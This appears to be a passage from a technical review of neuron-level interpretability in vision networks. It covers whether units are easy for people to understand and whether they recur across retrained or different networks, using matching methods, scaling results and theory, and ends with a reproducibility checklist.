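All four foundation models did worse than the supervised ViT-B, which is the same size. For DINOv2 and SigLIP, the gap was large with either heatmap. For CLIP and DINOv3, it shrank from more than six points to less than two with the second heatmap, and both then beat the small supervised network. Their lower scores for plausibility and agreement depend less on the choice of heatmap. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although their descriptions of these features agreed least.

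The selection of features may have helped the supervised networks, since it favoured features useful for sorting ImageNet photographs into classes. Foundation models may have clear features for things that rarely appear in ImageNet, and this experiment would miss them.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that a network's performance is unrelated to how interpretable its features are. With only six networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.8 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and click scores was −0.48, close to the −0.5 that the machine score gave for 835 networks. Both studies are therefore compatible with the same moderate decline in interpretability as accuracy rises.

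The concentration of a feature's activity was a better predictor. Features active in a small part of the image were easier to understand, with a correlation across networks of 0.91 for clicks and 0.82 for agreement. The team used the same heatmaps to score the clicks and to measure concentration, so the result for agreement is more convincing. DINOv3's training encourages local features, which could explain why people located its features more accurately than DINOv2's.

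The 2026 results confirm that newer networks aren't easier for people to understand and suggest that some are clearly harder, which the 2023 experiment had barely shown. However, the later study examined important features in the final representation, while the earlier one sampled units from many layers. An exploratory comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between the machine scores of a layer's own units and those of sparse-autoencoder features, but this doesn't make the two human studies directly comparable.

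### More concepts without easier units

These results seem to contradict the ranking by unique detectors, which put ResNet and DenseNet ahead of GoogLeNet. But the human score describes the average unit, while the number of unique detectors describes what a whole layer covers. The two comparisons also share only those three architectures, in versions of different depth, and AlexNet and VGG-16 weren't among the nine networks that people judged.

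Suppose people are right 95% of the time for a third of a layer's units and 75% of the time for the rest. The average is 82% whether the layer has 256 units or 2,048. But the wider layer has about 683 of the easier units instead of 85, so it can cover far more concepts. A ResNet with the wider layer could lead the ranking by unique detectors even though its typical unit is no easier to understand.

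Units that nobody can interpret also affect the two measures differently. Adding 200 such units, each with an accuracy of 50%, to the 256-unit layer would lower the average from 82% to 68%. It couldn't lower the number of unique detectors, because Network Dissection doesn't count units that match nothing. This matters because the networks with low machine scores differ from the others mainly in their worst units.

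How well a single unit matches a concept also may not show how easily people understand it. GoogLeNet's unit 759 counts as an airplane detector but also responds to white ellipsoids, so its photographs might confuse people. A curve unit can be easy to understand even if it matches nothing in Broden. The detector ranking also used only the last convolutional layer, while the two-choice experiments sampled units from throughout each network.

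The two measures may even move in opposite directions while a network is learning. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 passes through the images. The average machine score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, mostly because of later layers, and then declined as accuracy improved. In the AlexNet trained on Places205, object detectors began to appear only after about one pass. The networks and images differ, so this isn't proof, but Zimmermann and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation. A network may first learn simple features such as colours, which people recognise at once, and later replace them with more complex ones. Photographs that activate a unit for beds may show very different rooms, so they look less alike than photographs that activate a unit for blue.

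## Whether units recur when a network is retrained or replaced

Most of the studies described so far examined a single trained copy of each network. Training a network again might produce a different number of detectors, or the same number but entirely different units, so that no unit in the new network corresponds to, say, the old network's bed unit. Even without retraining, another laboratory that downloads what seems to be the same network might describe a unit differently because its software or weights differ.

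### Detector totals after a random restart

The three Places205 AlexNets that Zhou and colleagues retrained from new random weights all reached an accuracy of about 50.0%. They had similar numbers of unique detectors in conv5 and similar total numbers of detectors.

Copies with similar totals can still differ greatly in what their units detect. If one copy detects beds, lamps and cars and another detects sofas, trees and buses, both have three unique detectors. Even if both copies have a bed unit, one unit may respond to headboards and the other to pillows. A list of the concepts each copy detects would have shown how much they overlap, but the published comparison gives only totals.

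Zhou and colleagues write that their result matches earlier observations of "convergent learning", the idea that separately trained networks learn the same things. But the earlier study compared individual units and found much less agreement in conv5 than you would expect from the similar totals.

### Matching the units of separately trained AlexNets

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four AlexNets on ImageNet from different random weights. Their top-1 accuracies were almost identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The team ran the ImageNet validation images through the networks and compared every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another. For two units with activations aᵢ and bᵢ at the same position in the same image, the correlation is

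r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²]

where ā and b̄ are the units' mean activations. Suppose one unit has activations of 0, 0, 4 and 8 at four positions, and the other has 0, 10, 20 and 50. The means are 3 and 20, and the correlation is 240 / √(44 × 1,400) = 0.97. The second unit's values are much larger, but correlation ignores scale.

The next step is to pair up the units. Suppose a layer has three units in each network, with these correlations:

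| | P (dogs) | Q (grass) | R (stripes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (dog faces) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B (dog ears) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C (lawns) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In many-to-one matching, each unit in the first network is paired with its best match, even if another unit already has that partner. A and B both pair with P, C pairs with Q, and the average correlation is 0.8. In one-to-one matching, each partner can be used only once, and a program looks for the set of pairs with the highest total correlation. Here that set is A–P, B–R and C–Q, with a total of 1.7 and an average of 0.57. B is now paired with an almost unrelated unit, although P is much like it.

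Li and colleagues found that the two kinds of matching agreed for most units, especially the best-matched ones. Where the two disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match than the other. They suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same thing. For example, if one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one face unit will be left without a good partner.

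Many units had no good match under either method. The table shows how many units in one network had a match in another with a correlation above 0.5.

| Layer | Share of units with a match above 0.5 | Approximate number of units |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 83% | 80 of 96 |
| conv2 | 63% | 161 of 256 |
| conv3 | 37% | 142 of 384 |
| conv4 | 8% | 31 of 384 |
| conv5 | 25% | 64 of 256 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a low standard, because one unit then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. Yet three-quarters of the units in conv5, the layer that most detector studies of AlexNet examined, fall below it. It is therefore safest to treat a claim that AlexNet "has a unit for" some object in conv5 as a claim about one set of weights.

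The method may miss some real matches in the higher layers. If two units both respond to dog heads but one peaks one grid position to the left of the other, their correlation will be low, because the formula compares activations at the same position. But this can't explain why conv4 does so much worse than conv3 and conv5, since all three have maps of 13 × 13. Conv5 may do better than conv4 because it is closer to the class scores, and both networks have to produce the same classes, but this is a guess.

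Correlation could also miss a nonlinear relationship, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's. The results were similar, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

### Groups of units that carry the same information

A unit with no single match in another network may still respond to something that the other network represents with several units. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a program to predict each unit's activity in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other. A penalty on the weights pushed most of them to zero, leaving only the most useful units. Predicting a unit took an average of 4.7 units in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2.

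The team concludes that the networks share small groups of units that cover the same patterns but divide them up differently. The evidence for this is good in conv1 but weak in conv2. The heaviest penalty leaves almost no weights, so its prediction error of about 0.5 in every layer is roughly the error of predicting nothing. The error was 0.235 in conv1, less than half as much, and 0.392 in conv2, only about a quarter lower. In conv3 to conv5, the error was above 0.43 even without a penalty, and the team drew no conclusion because the training of the prediction program might have failed.

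### Whether wider networks agree more

In theory, two infinitely wide networks would have the same units, because randomness in the starting weights would average out. Brown and colleagues tested whether networks of practical width come close to this by training pairs of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, from the normal width up to 32 times that width. The average correlation between units after the best one-to-one matching hardly changed with width.

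This was surprising because other researchers had found that averaging the weights of two wide networks can produce a network almost as accurate as the originals, if the units of one are first reordered to best match the other's. That seemed to show that the units had become alike. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also works better in wider networks without reordering, and even when one of the two networks has random weights. Wide networks apparently tolerate disturbances to their weights better, whatever the source.

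In the same experiments, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones did at all but the narrowest widths. Perhaps untrained units mostly respond to simple properties such as brightness, so many of them rise and fall together. Whatever the reason, a correlation between trained units means little unless it is compared with the correlation between untrained ones.

Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze those blocks and trained the rest from new random weights. Freezing only two blocks considerably raised the correlation between units in the two networks, both in ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer on ImageNet. Both kinds of network have shortcuts that carry the output of early blocks to later ones, which may influence what each unit represents. Networks that share early layers, or that started from the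 same pretrained weights, therefore don't count as independent evidence that a unit recurs.

### Curve detectors in other architectures

Olah and colleagues make a broader claim, which they call universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their examples include curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a ResNet. *Curve Detectors* adds that every vision model the team explored in detail has units that detect curves.

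These examples are compatible with the low correlations between AlexNets because they meet a weaker standard. A network supports the claim if any of its thousands of units are curve detectors, even if none responds to exactly the same curves as a unit in InceptionV1. The examples also come from early layers, where Li and colleagues found the most matches.

Curve detectors were fairly predictable, since physiologists had already discovered them in the visual cortex of animals, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out. The high-low frequency detectors are better evidence because the team hadn't expected such units. In both cases, however, the researchers looked in other networks for a kind of unit they already knew. This can establish that some kinds recur, but not what share of a network's units do. Evidence that circuits recur is harder to obtain, because two networks could both have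 curve detectors but compute them differently. Comparing them requires an analysis of each network's weights like the one for InceptionV1.

### Searching for shared units without a list of concepts

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a search that doesn't depend on known kinds of unit. It covers five recognition networks: three ResNet-50s, trained with class labels, with captions (CLIP) and without labels (DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2), and two vision transformers, trained with DINO and MAE. It also covers three generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images from random numbers. The search has four steps:

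1. Generate 1,600 images with a GAN, recording the activation maps of its units, and run the images through a recognition network.
2. Enlarge the maps to a common size and correlate every GAN unit with every unit of the recognition network, whatever its layer.
3. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches.
4. Repeat this for the other recognition networks, keep the GAN units that have a partner in all of them, and merge GAN units that behave alike.

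Step 3 is stricter than many-to-one matching. If only the single best match counted, A–P and C–Q would remain in the earlier example, but B–P would not, because P's best match is A.

The search typically found around 50 shared concepts. With images of tench, a kind of fish, the shared units responded to the fish, to the head, hands and shirt of the person holding it, and to contours, shading and skin tone. Some of these have no label in Broden. The units recur in networks with different designs and training tasks, which differ much more than two training runs of AlexNet.

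But 50 is small compared with the 2,048 units in the last stage of ResNet-50 alone. The rule also sets no minimum correlation, so a fairly weak match can qualify if all the alternatives are weaker. Because the search often used images of a single class, such as one breed of dog, a pair that matches on those images might not match on others.

Units that correlate across networks can also be described wrongly, because both networks can learn the same coincidence from their training images. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, units in both a GAN and a DINO network were active where the tongue would have been. They may respond to the surroundings in which tongues usually appear.

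### How the shared population grows

A follow-up by some of the same researchers used much larger transformers. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched units in image-generating networks with units in recognition networks from three families: OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), DINOv2 and Pixio. The networks had between 80 million and 5 billion weights. The team used 50,000 generated images, spread evenly across the ImageNet classes, and kept a pair of units only if each was the other's best match.

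The number of shared units followed the formula

R = c × N^α

where N is the average number of units in the two networks, c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a network with 15 times as many units has about five times as many shared units, but their share of all units falls to about a third of what it was. Larger networks therefore have more units in common and also more units that are peculiar to each network.

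Untrained networks gave very few matches, and the number didn't rise systematically with size. This may be compatible with the high correlations that Brown and colleagues found between untrained networks, because the two measures differ. If many untrained units respond to brightness, they may all correlate well with the same few partners, and only a few pairs can then be each other's best match.

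Dravid and colleagues explain the formula as a result of limited space. In their account, the most useful features each get their own unit and so recur from network to network, while the rest share units in mixtures that differ between networks. If a feature's usefulness is proportional to r^(−β), where r is its rank, the number of features with their own unit grows as N^(1/β), so the measured values of α correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The good fit isn't strong support for this account, since the team developed it to explain the growth they had observed.

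A better test of the account is its prediction that shared units become easier to interpret in larger networks while the others don't. GPT-5.4, a language model, judged whether the 20 images that most activated each of several hundred OpenCLIP units had a single visual feature in common. As the networks grew, the proportion of units that met this criterion rose for shared units and fell for the others. Like the Mechanical Turk labels of 2014, this judgement leaves out a unit's weaker responses.

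### When units should agree

Zhou and Klindt approach the question from theory. In their model, each image depends on a set of hidden variables z, such as how much fur or sky it contains, and a network learns to predict the image's class. If the layer has enough units, the part of its output that affects the classification is

h(z) = Az

where A is a matrix of weights, so each unit is a weighted sum of the variables. Many different matrices allow equally good predictions. Two networks can therefore have the same accuracy and contain the same information without having a single unit in common.

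The correlation between units falls quickly when one of them mixes several variables. Suppose one network has a separate unit for each of n independent variables with equal variance, and a unit in another network adds the variables with equal weights. The mixed unit's correlation with each separate unit is 1/√n, or 0.71 for two variables and 0.45 for five. A unit that mixes five variables equally would have no match above 0.5, the threshold Li and colleagues used, even if the other network has a separate unit for each of the five.

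Zhou and Klindt prove that under stricter conditions, each unit must correspond to exactly one variable. The main conditions are that the variables and activations are never negative, the layer has exactly as many units as variables, and training favours small activations. Two networks that meet these conditions and reach the best solution would have the same units, apart from their order and scale.

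Training from different random starts can produce different units even when only one arrangement is best in theory, because training may not reach it. In a simulation with five variables, only 3 of 10 random starts came close to one variable per unit within a million training steps. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, all 10 did.

Zhou and Klindt compared units across four real networks: 4,096 units from layer fc6 of VGG-19, 2,048 from ResNet-50, 768 from ViT-B/16 and 384 from DINOv2. They ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through each network and found each unit's highest correlation, ignoring the sign, with any unit in another network. They compared this best-match correlation with the unit's machine interpretability score, which is high if the images that activate the unit most look alike. In all 12 comparisons (each of the four networks against each of the others),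 units with higher scores tended to have better matches.

The result suggests that the units people find easy to understand are also the most likely to recur, as the theory predicts. But it doesn't show that the theory's conditions are the reason, because the activations in the two transformers can be negative and DINOv2 learned without class labels. A simpler explanation is that units responding to a colour get high interpretability scores, and almost any network that receives colour images is likely to have similar units.

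The best-match correlation ignores sign, so two units count as a match even if one is active exactly when the other is not. A network with more units also has more candidates for the best match, so average values aren't comparable between VGG-19 and DINOv2. Zhou and Klindt made the same comparison between nerve cells in the visual cortex of two macaques. The relationship was again positive, at 0.158 in one direction and 0.135 in the other, but neither value was statistically significant.

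### Different networks under the same name

A laboratory that wants to check a published description needs the same weights. This is harder than it sounds, because the name "AlexNet" covers several designs:

| Version | Units in conv1 to conv5 | Inputs to conv2, conv4 and conv5 | Response normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2012 | 96, 256, 384, 384, 256 | half of the previous layer's units | before pooling |
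| Li and colleagues, in Caffe | 96, 256, 384, 384, 256 | all of the previous layer's units | after pooling |
| Torchvision | 64, 192, 384, 256, 256 | all of the previous layer's units | none |

Unit 300 in conv4 exists in the first two versions but not in torchvision's. Even a number that exists in every version refers to unrelated units, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Reordering them along with their connections does not change the network's output.

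A network's name can be incomplete even when it looks precise. Zhou and Klindt's main text lists "VGG-19", but their experimental details specify the version with batch normalization. Adding batch normalization to AlexNet greatly reduced the number of detectors in Zhou and colleagues' study. Torchvision also offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, with accuracies of about 76% and 81%. Either could be called "the pretrained ResNet-50", but there is no reason to expect unit 500 to respond to the same thing in both.

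Preprocessing can change a unit's responses even when the weights stay the same. Caffe's networks take colour channels in the order blue, green, red, with an average subtracted from pixel values of 0 to 255. Torchvision's take red, green, blue, with values scaled to between 0 and 1 and then standardised. If an experimenter gives a Caffe network images in torchvision's colour order, a unit for red patches will seem to detect blue ones, while a unit for black-and-white edges will behave almost normally. The mistake is easy to overlook because the network will still classify many photographs correctly.

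Layer names cause further confusion. AlexNet's conv5 is "features.10" in torchvision, and the InceptionV1 layer that contains the ten curve detectors is "mixed3b" in Lucid but "inception3b" in torchvision. A name may also not specify whether activations were taken before or after ReLU. This hardly matters for Network Dissection, which uses only the highest activations, but it changes averages and correlations. In torchvision's AlexNet, ReLU overwrites its input, so a program that saves the output of "features.10" without copying it can end up with the values after ReLU.

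Descriptions can also change with the probe images, so having the right network isn't enough. To make a result about single units repeatable, a paper needs to report:

- the exact architecture, including layer widths and whether it has batch normalization
- the weights, with the file or release they came from and the images they were trained on
- the image size, cropping, colour order and scaling
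- the layer's name in the software used, whether the activations come from before or after ReLU, and whether unit numbers start at 0 or 1
- the probe images and concept labels, with the version of each
- the labelling or matching code, with all its thresholds
- for claims about an architecture or training method, the results of several independent training runs, with an untrained network as a baseline for any matching of units
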